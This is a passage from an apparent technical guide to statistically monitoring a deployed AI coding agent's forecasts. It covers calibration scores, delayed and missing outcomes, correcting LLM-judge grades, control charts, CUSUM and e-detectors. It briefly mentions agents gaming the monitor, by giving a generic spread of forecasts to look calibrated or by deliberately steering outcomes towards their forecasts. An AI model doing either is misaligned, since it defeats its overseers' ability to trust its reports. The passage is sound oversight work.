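A forecast of running time or cost needs a different score, because a ten-minute error is serious on a five-minute task but trivial on a day-long one. If the agent gives a full probability distribution, the operator can use the probability integral transform. This converts the actual result into u, the probability the agent assigned to results at or below it. If the agent gave a 90% chance of finishing within 30 minutes and the task took exactly 30, u is 0.9.

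If an agent is calibrated, a tenth of results should fall below its 10% mark, another tenth between its 10% and 20% marks, and so on, so a histogram of u should be flat from 0 to 1. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger, 2023) explains the other shapes using weather forecasts. A U shape means the stated ranges are too narrow, a hump means they are too wide, and a slope means the forecasts are consistently too high or too low.

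Suppose the agent's median forecast is 10 minutes, its 90% mark is 30 minutes, and the times follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for durations. If every task starts taking twice as long, the share of tasks that take more than 30 minutes rises from 10% to about 32%. The operator can track u − 0.5 much like the signed error.

If the agent can't give a sensible distribution, the operator can ask for nine separate estimates and record where the actual time ranks among them. Allen and colleagues do this with weather forecasts. If the estimates are well calibrated, all ten ranks should be equally common, and a histogram of them should be flat. Repeated answers from one model may be too similar, which would make the histogram U-shaped from the start, so the operator would look for a change in its shape. An agent can produce a flat histogram by giving its usual spread of running times for every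 task, and calibrated success forecasts have the same weakness.

### Late and missing outcomes

The operator can't compute any of these scores until y is known. Tests may finish in minutes, but a reviewer may take a week to accept the code. Medicine has similar delays. In *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024) study a model that predicts whether a patient will need an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. A return may happen on day three, but the hospital can't rule one out until day 30.

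Recorded success rates can be misleading when successes and failures take different times to confirm. Suppose the coding agent's failures show up the same day, while its successes take a week to confirm. Then its workload doubles from 50 tasks a day to 100. For the next week, each day brings 30 failures from the larger workload and 35 successes from the old one. The recorded success rate falls from 70% to 54%, as it would if the agent's odds of success had halved, even though the agent hasn't changed.

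The remedy is to give every task the same waiting period and group the results by the date of the prediction. This adds a week to the detection delay, but the operator can keep a separate record of fast results, such as the tests, as an early warning. The agent will also make new predictions before the outcomes of earlier ones are known, which requires a correction described in "Tests that allow checking after every task".

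Some outcomes are never recorded, however long the operator waits. If half the success records were permanently lost, the recorded success rate would again be 54%. Missing outcomes do less harm when the chance that an outcome is missing depends only on the stated prediction. If the operator checks every task forecast at 45% but only a random fifth of those forecast at 95%, comparing the forecast with the success rate within each group is still fair. If users report failures but not successes, the comparison is biased. Feng and colleagues connect this to verification bias, a long-known problem with medical tests in which the test result affects whether the patient gets the biopsy that would settle the diagnosis.

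Checking every outcome in a random sample guards against this. The operator can also calculate how much the gaps could matter. If 10% of outcomes are missing and 70% of the known outcomes are successes, the true success rate must be between 63% and 73%, so the gaps alone couldn't hide a fall to 54%.

### Outcomes graded by a model

For work without a test suite, another language model often decides whether the agent succeeded. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how its mistakes distort the success rate. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of real failures that it rejects. On average,

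pass rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true success rate + (1 − specificity)

A grader can look accurate on a healthy agent and still hide much of a decline. In one of their examples, the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so the multiplier is 0.6. It gives the healthy coding agent a pass rate of 0.72, close to the true rate of 0.70. After the agent's odds of success halve, the true rate is 0.54 but the pass rate is 0.62. The pass rate has fallen by 0.10 instead of 0.16, so the monitor needs about 2.7 times as many tasks to detect the decline with the same confidence.

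With other graders, the fall of 0.16 would be much harder to detect. In the code reviews described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5's error rates give a multiplier of 0.15, so the fall would appear as 0.02. GPT-6 Astra's multiplier was 0.02, so it would appear as about 0.003. Both models may grade ordinary work more accurately, but the operator has to measure their error rates on that work to find out.

People can check a small sample to correct the grades. The Rogan–Gladen correction estimates the grader's sensitivity and specificity from the sample and solves the equation above for the true success rate:

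true success rate = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Correcting for the grader's errors changes a pass rate of 0.624 to (0.624 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 0.54. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples with this grader, about 200 human-checked items give a 95% confidence interval 0.1 wide, assuming an unlimited supply of automatic grades. With an interval that wide, you could detect a fall of 0.16 but not one of 0.03.

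The correction becomes unreliable if the grader is weak or the sample contains too few examples of one class, because the formula then divides by a small or badly estimated number. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one sample had only three examples of one class, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. When an agent rarely fails, the sample will contain few failures, so the operator may have to check extra ones.

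The other main method takes the average automatic grade over all tasks and adds the average difference between human and automatic grades in the checked sample. It needs no estimate of sensitivity or specificity, and it is unbiased however poor the grader is, provided the sample is a random draw from current work. An old sample can bias the estimate. When the coding agent was healthy, the average difference was 0.70 − 0.72, or −0.02. Adding that to the later automatic pass rate of 0.62 gives 0.60, well above the true 0.54.

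The Rogan–Gladen correction does not have this weakness. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction's human-checked sample can even be reused for a different model, as long as the grader makes mistakes at the same rates. Those rates could change if the agent starts making a new kind of mistake that the grader tends to overlook, so some fresh human checks are useful with either method.

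Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, tested the second method on a small language model answering questions. Each step supplied one answer with a true label and 15 that another model had labelled. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average error rate passed the permitted limit at step 280. A monitor using only the true labels raised its alarm at about step 530. Adding the automatic labels moved the alarm to about step 500. With GPT-4.1 as the labeller and a weight that adapted to the labeller's recent reliability, the alarm came at step 450. With the weakest labeller, it came at step 509. The automatic labels led to earlier alarms, but they didn't make up for having so few true labels.

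Such a monitor can be slow to raise an alarm. *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, from the documentation of the Python library glide, simulates one that automatically grades 100 conversations a week and sends 20 of them to people for review. The true rate of made-up answers starts at 28% and passes the 30% limit in week 18. The monitor doesn't raise an alarm until week 38, when the rate is about 55%, partly because it averages over every week since the start.

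The people who check the sample should not see the agent's forecast or the automatic grade. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the automatic grade, which the paper acknowledges may have biased the human labels towards agreeing with it.

### Predictions that change the outcome

Even an outcome recorded promptly and correctly can mislead if someone acted on the prediction. The closest precedent is in hospitals, where doctors may give preventive treatment to a patient whom a model predicts is at high risk. If the treatment keeps the patient well, the prediction looks wrong because the doctors acted on it. Statisticians call this performativity.

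The same thing happens if engineers help the coding agent with tasks it expects to fail. Suppose the agent forecasts a 45% chance of success on hard tasks and succeeds on 45% of those it does alone. Engineers help with a random half of the hard tasks, and 80% of those succeed. The overall success rate is about 63%, so the agent appears to underestimate itself. If the agent's odds of succeeding alone then halve, its success rate on those tasks falls to 29%, but the overall rate falls only half as much, to about 55%, which is still above the forecast. If the engineers respond by helping with two-thirds of the hard tasks, the overall rate returns to about 63% and no longer shows the decline.

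Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, ask when a hospital can monitor only the patients who received no extra treatment. These patients are mostly low-risk, so their average outcome is misleading, and the hospital should instead compare patients with the same predicted risk. This comparison is valid if, among such patients, the decision to treat is unrelated to how they would have fared without treatment, or if any bias from the choice of patients stays the same over time.

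For the coding agent, the operator would record which tasks received help and score only the rest, separately for each stated probability. In the example, this shows the full fall from 45% to 29%. The scores could still mislead if engineers read the code and help with tasks that look harder than the forecast suggests, especially if they change how they choose those tasks.

In Feng and colleagues' simulations, the more closely doctors followed the model, the longer the monitor generally took to detect a decline. When the decline was worst among high-risk patients, most of the patients who would have revealed it were receiving treatment. The team also applied their monitor to hospital data on nausea after surgery, using the first 200 patients as the baseline. Monitoring began in December 2019 and the alarm came in late 2020. The team lists three possible explanations: a change in how the hospital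 gave anti-nausea drugs, a different mix of surgical patients during the pandemic, and the effects of COVID-19 on patients' health. The alarm shows that the monitor can respond to a change in real data, but doesn't show that the model had deteriorated. The analysis also assumed that the first condition held.

The readmission study compared several monitors in simulation. One that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to detect a change that affected every patient, but among the slowest in some other cases. Assigning treatment at random, the obvious remedy, sped up detection when the change concerned the treatment that doctors rarely chose, because it produced more of those cases, but slowed detection when the change concerned the common treatment.

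A later paper, *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026), tests whether predictions affect outcomes by assigning predictions at random and comparing the results. An operator could do this without giving anyone a false forecast by showing engineers the real forecast on randomly chosen tasks and hiding it on the rest. If seeing the forecast raises success from 45% to 60%, the paper's formula gives a sample size of about 85 tasks per group. For a rise from 45% to 50%, it gives about 770. With these sample sizes, the test would detect the effect only about half the time, because the formula gives the size at which the expected difference just reaches statistical significance. The test may therefore miss small effects, though these also distort the prediction errors less.

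*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes two further options. One is a hold-out group that receives standard treatment whatever the model predicts. For the coding agent, this would be a random set of tasks that nobody helps with. The other, CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, tries to determine whether the model's own predictions or something else caused a change in the data. These methods are meant for cases where people respond to a forecast in good faith. The section "Agents that try to pass the monitor" covers the harder case of an agent that deliberately steers outcomes towards its own forecasts.

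## Plotting the errors on a control chart

A control chart plots measurements in time order, with a centre line at the healthy average and limits that a healthy process seldom crosses. For the coding agent, the measurements are its prediction errors. The three standard charts differ in how they treat old errors. A Shewhart chart uses only the current period's errors. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart gives older errors less weight. A CUSUM chart keeps a running sum of the errors, which restarts from zero whenever the evidence favours no change.

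### The three charts

To use a Shewhart chart, the operator adds up each day's signed errors, y − p. If the forecasts are calibrated and the tasks independent, the total averages zero, and its variance is the sum of p(1 − p) over the day's tasks. The usual "three-sigma" chart raises an alarm when the total is more than three standard deviations from zero:

|Σ(y − p)| > 3 √Σp(1 − p)

The coding agent averages 35 successes a day when healthy, and its limit is 9.7 in either direction, so the alarm goes off at 25 or fewer successes or at 45 or more.

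For measurements that follow a normal distribution, a healthy process crosses each limit 0.135% of the time. *What are Control Charts?*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, warns that skewed data change this risk, and counts of successes are slightly skewed. In a day, the healthy coding agent has a 0.24% chance of 25 or fewer successes and a 0.07% chance of 45 or more, so the lower limit alone gives a false alarm about once in 422 days.

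The EWMA blends each new measurement x with the previous average:

z = λx + (1 − λ) × previous z

If λ is 0.2, today's count of successes has a weight of 0.2, yesterday's 0.16 and the count from ten days ago about 0.02. Averaging reduces random variation, so the limits can be tighter. Once the chart has run for a while, the standard deviation of z is that of x multiplied by √(λ/(2 − λ)), which is one third when λ is 0.2. Three-sigma limits for the coding agent are therefore 3.2 successes either side of 35. If its odds of success halve, the expected value of z falls to 33.4 on the first day, 32.1 on the second and 31.1 on the third, which is below the lower limit of 31.8.

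A CUSUM that watches for a fall in x uses

C = max(0, previous C + μ − K − x)

Here μ is the healthy average and K is an allowance, usually half the fall the operator wants to catch. C rises only when a result is more than K below average, so a result slightly below average lowers it. The alarm goes off when C passes a threshold, h. In machine-learning software, this is often called the Page–Hinkley test. Franck and colleagues note that this version usually replaces μ with the average of all the data so far. That matters for the choice of baseline, discussed in "Setting the baseline and deciding when to reset it".

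A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, compares the charts on normally distributed measurements. The table gives the average number of measurements until an alarm.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart | EWMA (λ = 0.2) | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 40 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

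The Shewhart chart is by far the slowest to detect small shifts and slightly the fastest to detect large ones. Its lead on large shifts is overstated, because this Shewhart chart also gives more false alarms. Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, set both the Shewhart chart and the EWMA to one false alarm per 500 measurements. With λ at 0.25, the EWMA needed about 11 measurements to catch a shift of one standard deviation, and the Shewhart chart needed 55. For a shift of three standard deviations, the Shewhart chart needed 2.15 measurements and the EWMA needed 2.26.

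Lucas and Saccucci found little practical difference between the EWMA and the CUSUM. The best λ depends on the size of the shift to be caught. With a false alarm every 500 measurements, it is about 0.05 for a shift of half a standard deviation and 0.36 for a shift of two. An EWMA has some inertia, because if z happens by chance to be near its upper limit when the trouble starts, it has further to fall. In their worst case, this raised the delay in catching a shift of one standard deviation from about 10 measurements to 13. Adding wide Shewhart limits, at 4 to 4.5 standard deviations, helps catch large sudden changes.

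The best choice of chart depends on how fast the success rate falls as well as how far. Suppose the coding agent's success rate falls from 0.70 by half a percentage point a day. On the tenth day it is 0.65, but a three-sigma Shewhart chart has only a 2% chance of raising an alarm that day because it ignores the previous nine days' data. The EWMA and the CUSUM retain some of that evidence. A Shewhart chart works well for a sudden collapse, when earlier data provide little useful evidence.

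Whether a change counts as small also depends on how many tasks go into each point. Halving the coding agent's odds shifts the outcome of a single task by about 0.35 standard deviations but shifts the daily count by 2.5. Larger batches can therefore make a Shewhart chart more sensitive, but only to the extent that chance affects each task separately. Lucas and Saccucci note that many chemical processes also vary between batches, and taking more samples from one batch doesn't reduce that variation. A coding agent whose tools all slow down on busy days would have the same problem.

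### Correcting the raw predictions

A CUSUM for calibration needs forecasts that start out calibrated. Franck and colleagues correct a raw prediction x with two numbers, δ and γ:

g(x) = δx^γ / (δx^γ + (1 − x)^γ)

The formula multiplies a forecast's log-odds, the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x), by γ and then adds ln δ. A δ below 1 lowers every forecast. A γ below 1 pulls forecasts towards 0.5, and a γ above 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1. If δ and γ both equal 1, the forecasts stay the same.

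The overconfident agent stated 99% on easy tasks and 80% on hard ones, but succeeded on 95% and 45%. Correcting its forecasts takes a δ of about 0.21 and a γ of about 0.98. Its error is almost purely a shift, since it overstates its odds of success roughly fivefold on both kinds of task. Franck and colleagues' image classifier instead made forecasts that were too extreme. The correction fitted to its confidence scores for 10,000 pictures had a δ of 0.89 and a γ of 0.17, which turns a 99% forecast into 66% and a 1% forecast into 29%.

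The operator chooses the δ and γ that make the recorded outcomes most probable, which is about as hard as fitting an ordinary logistic regression. The outcomes should be ones the agent wasn't trained on. No values of δ and γ can move a forecast of exactly 0% or 100%, which is another reason to keep forecasts away from those extremes.

### Scoring the evidence for a change

The operator next chooses another pair of values for δ and γ to represent the miscalibration the chart should detect. For example, δ = ½ and γ = 1 represent halved odds of success. For each task, the chart then compares the hypothesis that the success probability is the corrected forecast, p, with the hypothesis that it is the lower figure, g(p).

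The score W is ln(g/p) after a success and ln((1 − g)/(1 − p)) after a failure, where p is the forecast probability of success and g is the probability of success under the suspected fault. These log-likelihood ratios are positive when the outcome is more probable under the suspected fault and negative when it is more probable under the forecast. At a forecast of 0.70, g is 0.538, so each success adds ln(0.538/0.70), or −0.262, and each failure adds ln(0.462/0.30), or +0.431.

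While the agent is healthy, 70% of outcomes add −0.262 and 30% add +0.431, so the sum drifts by −0.054 a task. After its odds halve, the drift becomes +0.058. The running sum is

S = max(0, previous S + W)

The scores also depend on how surprising each outcome is. A failure adds 0.64 if the forecast chance of success was 95%, but only 0.25 if it was 45%. A success on the 95% task subtracts 0.05, because success is likely under both hypotheses.

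The calibration CUSUM generalises the chart in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000), which corresponds to γ = 1. The paper used records of 6,994 heart operations at one British centre, with an estimate of each patient's risk before surgery. An unadjusted CUSUM raised one alarm suggesting that the trainee surgeons were doing unusually well, and another suggesting that an experienced surgeon was doing badly. Both alarms disappeared once the scores took account of risk, because trainees operated on lower-risk patients. The calibration CUSUM gives the same protection against false alarms to an agent that moves to harder work and adjusts its forecasts to match.

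Steiner and colleagues also compared these scores with plain errors, the observed outcome minus the predicted risk. With both charts set to one false alarm per 9,600 patients, the log-likelihood scores detected a doubling of the odds of death after 215 patients on average, and the plain errors after 485. Plain errors are slower partly because they contain no allowance K. They average zero for a surgeon whose results match the predictions, so the sum doesn't tend to fall after a run of bad luck, and the threshold has to be higher. Moustakides proved in 1986 that log-likelihood scores give the shortest delay of any scheme with the same false-alarm interval, provided the change is the one the chart was designed for.

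Hospitals often plot the running total of plain errors anyway, to follow results case by case. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, recommend running the risk-adjusted CUSUM in the background and using it, rather than the plot, to trigger alarms.

### Eleven tasks by hand

Here is an invented run of eleven tasks, all forecast at 0.70, on the chart for halved odds.

| Task | Outcome | Score | Running sum |
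|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | −0.26 | 0 |
| 2 | Failure | +0.43 | 0.43 |
| 3 | Success | −0.26 | 0.17 |
| 4 | Success | −0.26 | 0 |
| 5 | Failure | +0.43 | 0.43 |
| 6 | Failure | +0.43 | 0.86 |
| 7 | Success | −0.26 | 0.60 |
| 8 | Failure | +0.43 | 1.03 |
| 9 | Success | −0.26 | 0.77 |
| 10 | Failure | +0.43 | 1.20 |
| 11 | Failure | +0.43 | 1.63 |

At task 4 the sum would have been −0.09, so the chart resets it to zero. Without that rule, good work would push the sum below zero and delay the detection of later trouble. A hundred healthy tasks would take the sum to about −5.4 on average, and if the odds then halved, the sum would need about 95 more tasks to return to zero.

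Six failures in eleven tasks is poor for an agent expected to fail three times in ten, but the sum is still only 1.63. The alarm threshold used below is 6.8. An agent that starts from zero and fails every task would reach it on the 16th.

### Limits that follow the forecasts

A fixed threshold gives a steady rate of false alarms when every forecast is the same, say 0.70, but not when forecasts vary. Tasks forecast at 0.95 produce many tiny negative scores and a few large positive ones, so a healthy agent's scores add up differently on these tasks than on harder ones. Franck and colleagues therefore calculate a new limit after each prediction by simulating healthy agents that made the same forecasts.

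Suppose the operator accepts a 0.5% chance of a false alarm at each step and simulates 5,000 agents.

1. For each simulated agent, draw a success with probability p, the real agent's corrected forecast, and a failure otherwise.
2. Score the outcome and update that agent's running sum, never letting it fall below zero.
3. Set the limit at the value that only 0.5% of the sums, or 25 of them, exceed. If the real agent's sum is above the limit, raise the alarm.
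4. Discard the simulated sums above the limit. Draw 5,000 starting values for the next step from the rest, with repeats allowed.

Discarding the highest sums keeps the false-alarm chance at about 0.5% at each step, given no alarm so far. The average time to a false alarm should then be about 200 steps. Making false alarms rarer requires more simulations, because the limit depends on the most extreme results. For their image classifier, Franck and colleagues set the false-alarm chance at one in 100,000 and ran 100,000 simulations, so each limit depended on roughly the highest sum alone.

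The simulation draws each outcome independently. If a broken tool makes failures cluster, the real sum will reach the limit more often than the simulated sums do.

### Compared with a daily chart

For the coding agent, a fixed threshold of about 6.8 gives the CUSUM one false alarm per 21,000 tasks. The lower limit of the three-sigma chart of daily successes has the same false alarm rate, so the two charts can be compared directly. The section "Choosing how many false alarms to accept" covers whether that rate is sensible.

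| True success rate | Daily three-sigma chart | CUSUM for halved odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (healthy) | 422 days | 422 days |
| 0.65 (small fall) | 48 days | 25 days |
| 0.54 (halved odds) | 2.9 days | 2.1 days |
| 0.30 (large fall) | 1.0 day | 0.6 days |

These are average times to an alarm when the fall comes at the start of a day and the CUSUM is at zero. The daily figures come from exact binomial probabilities. The CUSUM figures are approximations that should be accurate to within a few per cent. Steiner and colleagues get more precise figures by dividing the range from zero to the threshold into about 250 steps, calculating the chance that the next case moves the sum from each step to every other, and solving the resulting equations for the average run length.

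The CUSUM is faster in every row, even for the large fall, where a Shewhart chart should do best. That is because the daily chart can't raise an alarm until the day is over. It almost always detects the large fall that evening, but the CUSUM usually detects it after about 31 tasks. If the operator checks the charts only once a day, the two are about equally good at detecting a large fall.

The CUSUM detects the small fall, to a success rate of 0.65, only through an unlucky run of failures, because at that rate its sum still drifts down on average. The sum drifts upwards only if the success rate is below about 0.62, where the evidence starts to favour halved odds over no change. An operator worried about a fall to 0.65 can design the chart for a smaller change, such as odds reduced by a fifth, but it will then respond slightly more slowly to bigger falls.

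### Trials of the calibration CUSUM

Franck and colleagues tested the chart on simulated forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1, with the chance of a false alarm set at one in 200. With one outcome per step and a chart for doubled odds, false alarms came every 234 observations on average. They say the average exceeded 200 because the scores can take only certain values. In their other healthy settings, the average ranged from 205 to 225.

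When the odds doubled, the chart took 37 observations on average to raise an alarm. When they halved, a chart for halved odds took 38 on average, with half the alarms coming within 30 observations and one in ten taking more than 76. The simulations used a false-alarm interval of 234 observations to save computing time. The coding agent would complete that many tasks in under five days, which is far too often for false alarms, but a longer interval would lengthen the delays in detecting real changes. Franck and colleagues also designed each simulated chart to detect exactly the change that occurred, and an operator can't count on having such a match.

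Their image-classification case is a harder test because the miscalibration came from a real model. They trained a classifier on 40,000 small pictures of vehicles and animals, excluding aeroplanes and birds, and fitted the log-odds correction without those two types as well. The chart raised no alarm during the first 3,500 pictures, which were all of familiar types. From observation 3,501, half the pictures showed aeroplanes or birds, and the alarm came at observation 3,533. When the classifier had been trained on every type, the chart raised no alarm across all 7,500 pictures. Without the correction, the sum climbed almost from the beginning, because the raw confidence scores were miscalibrated before anything changed.

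This is one run of one classifier, and the new types arrived all at once and in large numbers. Franck and colleagues expect a longer delay if new types appear only occasionally. For an agent, the equivalent would be a few unfamiliar tasks mixed into a familiar workload.

### Why one chart is not enough

Each CUSUM looks for one kind of miscalibration, so Franck and colleagues describe four:

| Chart | Example setting | What it looks for |
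|---|---|---|
| Shift down | δ = ½, γ = 1 | Success less often than forecast |
| Shift up | δ = 2, γ = 1 | Success more often than forecast |
| Scale down | δ = 1, γ = ½ | Forecasts too extreme (overconfidence) |
| Scale up | δ = 1, γ = 2 | Forecasts too close to 50% (underconfidence) |

In the image case, the shift-up and scale-down charts detected the new types but the other two missed them, so an operator running only the shift-down chart would have had no warning.

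A chart designed to detect a shift in one direction can miss a serious fault in the other. At a forecast of 0.70, the shift-up chart adds 0.16 for a success and subtracts 0.53 for a failure. When the coding agent's odds of success halve, its average score falls from −0.05 to −0.16, which keeps the chart even closer to zero than before.

An operator who only fears decline still has a reason to watch for improvement, because an unnoticed improvement can hide a later decline. Suppose the agent improves until it succeeds on 80% of its tasks, while its corrected forecast stays at 0.70. If its odds of success then halve, its success rate falls to 67%, but the sum on the shift-down chart still drifts towards zero. Steiner and colleagues ran a second chart to detect improvements for this reason, and advise re-estimating the failure rate when it signals one. They also noted that surgeons who overestimate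 their patients' risk, knowingly or not, will always seem to do better than predicted. An agent that underestimates its chances of success would also seem to do better than predicted.

The scale charts, like the adjusted Brier score, can catch faults that cancel out in the total number of successes. Suppose an agent forecasts 90% on half its tasks and 10% on the rest, then begins to succeed on 75% of the first group and 25% of the second. A shift chart's average drift doesn't change, because its sum depends on the outcomes only through the number of successes, which stays the same on average. The scale-down chart's average score rises from −0.07 to +0.09 per task.

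The scale charts add almost nothing for the coding agent that always forecasts 0.70. Setting γ to ½ turns 0.70 into 0.60, so its scale-down chart is a shift-down chart designed for a smaller fall. The scale charts are useful only if the forecasts vary, and a forecast of 50% adds nothing to either of them because changing γ leaves it at 50%. Each of the four charts can also raise false alarms, so running them together requires a stricter limit on each than it would need alone.

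## Tests that allow checking after every task

An ordinary significance test is valid only if the operator runs it once, on a sample whose size was fixed in advance. An operator monitoring an agent would rather check after every task and stop as soon as something seems wrong, but repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. Suppose the operator tests after each task whether the average error so far differs from zero at the 5% level. If the errors are normally distributed, a healthy agent has a 5% chance of failing the first check, but a 19% chance of failing at least one of the first ten, 37% for the first hundred and 53% for the first thousand.

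Each check is another chance for a healthy agent to fail by luck. Ten tests at the 5% level on separate samples would carry a 40% risk of at least one false alarm. The risk grows more slowly when successive checks share most of their data, but it keeps growing, and a healthy agent that works for long enough is certain to fail a check eventually.

Waiting for a fixed date to run a test can hide a bias that appeared earlier. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) describes a weather forecaster who plans to test a year of forecasts but notices a strong bias after six months. If she tests then, the usual test is no longer valid, because the data influenced when she ran it. If she waits, the bias may reverse in the second half of the year, and the full record may look unbiased.

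### Wald's test

The earliest solution is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. It compares two hypotheses about the probability of success, which for the coding agent are the forecast of 0.70 and 0.538, the probability if the odds of success were halved. After each task, the operator multiplies a running ratio by 0.538/0.70, or 0.769, if the agent succeeded and by 0.462/0.30, or 1.538, if it failed. The CUSUM adds the logarithms of these same factors to its sum.

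The test ends when the ratio crosses either of two limits. If the operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a halving of the odds, Wald's approximate limits are 0.90/0.05, or 18, for raising the alarm, and 0.10/0.95, or 0.105, for clearing the agent. The test takes roughly 40 tasks on average, whichever hypothesis is true. A test with a fixed sample size and the same error rates needs about 75.

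A verdict of "healthy" isn't much use in monitoring, since an agent can break after it has been cleared. Arnold and colleagues consider such rigid stopping rules usually undesirable for monitoring forecasts. Methods based on e-values drop the lower limit and keep updating the ratio.

### Betting against the forecasts

The running ratio can also be read as money. Imagine a bettor who thinks the agent's odds have halved. She starts with $1 and stakes all her capital on every task, so a success multiplies it by 0.769 and a failure by 1.538. If the forecast of 0.70 is right, the expected factor is

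0.70 × 0.769 + 0.30 × 1.538 = 0.538 + 0.462 = 1

The bet is fair. It stays fair at any other forecast p, with g as the bettor's own probability of success, because

p × (g/p) + (1 − p) × (1 − g)/(1 − p) = g + (1 − g) = 1

She can choose a new g for each task, as long as she picks it before the outcome is known. Her capital is an e-value, a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most one if the hypothesis under test is true. Here the hypothesis is that the forecasts are calibrated, so a large amount of capital is evidence that they are not.

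Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits the chance that a bettor makes a large profit by luck. If the forecasts are calibrated, a bettor who starts with $1 has at most a probability α of ever reaching $1/α. An alarm set to go off at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever being false, however often the operator checks.

To prove this, suppose the bettor stops as soon as she has $20. Every bet was fair, and no rule for when to stop can make fair bets profitable on average, so her expected capital is still at most $1. If she reaches $20 with probability q, her expected capital is at least 20q dollars. So 20q is at most 1, and q is at most 5%.

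If the agent's odds have halved from the start, her capital typically grows by about 6% a task and passes $20 after about 55 tasks. If the agent has instead improved, she loses money, and someone betting on improvement would make money. Arnold and colleagues point out more generally that falling capital doesn't show that forecasts are calibrated, because they may be wrong in a way the bettor didn't bet on.

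The tasks don't have to be independent, but each forecast has to be right given everything that happened before it. If a broken tool makes failures cluster, a constant forecast of 0.70 is too high just after a failure, and the guarantee no longer applies. The correction for overconfidence also has to be right. If the agent's true success rate is 69% when the corrected forecast is 70%, the average factor per task is 1.008, which doubles the expected capital over 100 tasks.

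### Starting a new bet at every task

Ville's inequality covers a single bet that begins with the first task, so it suits testing whether the forecasts have been calibrated all along. A monitor usually needs to detect a change at an unknown time, and a single bet does this very slowly, as would a CUSUM without resets. If the odds halve after 1,000 healthy tasks, the bettor needs about 1,000 more tasks, or 20 days, to recover her losses and reach $20.

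Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new bettor, with a new dollar, at every task. Whenever the change comes, someone has just started with her money intact. The operator can track either the bettors' total capital or the capital of the richest one. The total gives the e-Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, or e-SR:

M = L × (previous M + 1)

The largest gives the e-CUSUM:

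M = L × max(previous M, 1)

Both start at M = 0, and L is the latest factor, which is 0.769 or 1.538 for the coding agent. The worked example for the CUSUM had eleven tasks, including six failures. After those tasks, a single bettor who started at the first task would have $3.57, the richest of the eleven bettors would have $5.10, and all eleven together would have $34.25.

The alarm goes off when M reaches a limit b. By then, the bettors have put in one dollar for each task so far. If the agent is healthy and every bet is fair, the bettors' expected total at the alarm can't exceed the expected amount they have put in. Since that total is at least b, the expected number of tasks before the alarm is also at least b. An operator who wants false alarms to be at least 21,000 tasks apart on average, like those of the CUSUM for the coding agent, can set b to 21,000 without running a simulation.

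The same limit is safe for the e-CUSUM, because the richest bettor never has more than the total, but it is often far too strict. For the coding agent, it would produce a false alarm about once every 500,000 tasks. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend e-SR when the operator can't work out a less strict limit for the e-CUSUM, because at the same limit e-SR never raises the alarm later than the e-CUSUM does.

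Any average of e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the operator can run all four calibration charts at once by running an e-SR for each, averaging the four values and keeping the limit at 21,000. At worst, one of them has to reach 84,000 alone, which delays the alarm by about 24 tasks when the odds halve. The guarantee would not hold if the operator used the largest of the four values instead of the average.

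E-detectors can also work without a full model of healthy behaviour. Shin and colleagues applied one to the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team's winning and losing margins from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the team's average margin before any change was −1 or lower. They set the alarm limit so that false alarms would be at least 1,000 games apart on average. The detector raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James rejoined the team. They knew about his return when they chose the example, so the example illustrates the method more than it tests it.

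### What the limit guarantees

A rule can have a long average interval between false alarms and still carry a high risk of an early one. For example, a rule that tosses a coin at the first task, raises the alarm on heads and otherwise waits 42,000 tasks also averages 21,000, but it has a 50% chance of a false alarm at the first task. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proves that e-detectors rule this out. With a limit of b, the chance of a false alarm within the first t tasks is at most t/b. For the coding agent, that is 0.24% on the first day and 4.8% over the first 1,000 tasks. If the operator decides along the way when to stop monitoring, a similar bound holds with the expected number of tasks monitored in place of t.

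Ramdas also proves the converse, that any alarm rule satisfying this bound for every way of choosing when to stop watching is equivalent to some e-detector with limit b. The proof uses an e-detector that stays at zero until the rule raises its alarm and then jumps to b. This result shows which rules the framework can express, but not how to find one that detects changes quickly. Rules that control only the average interval correspond to a broader class, which Ramdas calls weak e-detectors. His example is a Shewhart chart with time-varying limits, which has exactly the intended average interval but breaks the stronger bound.

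### Tests on weather forecasts

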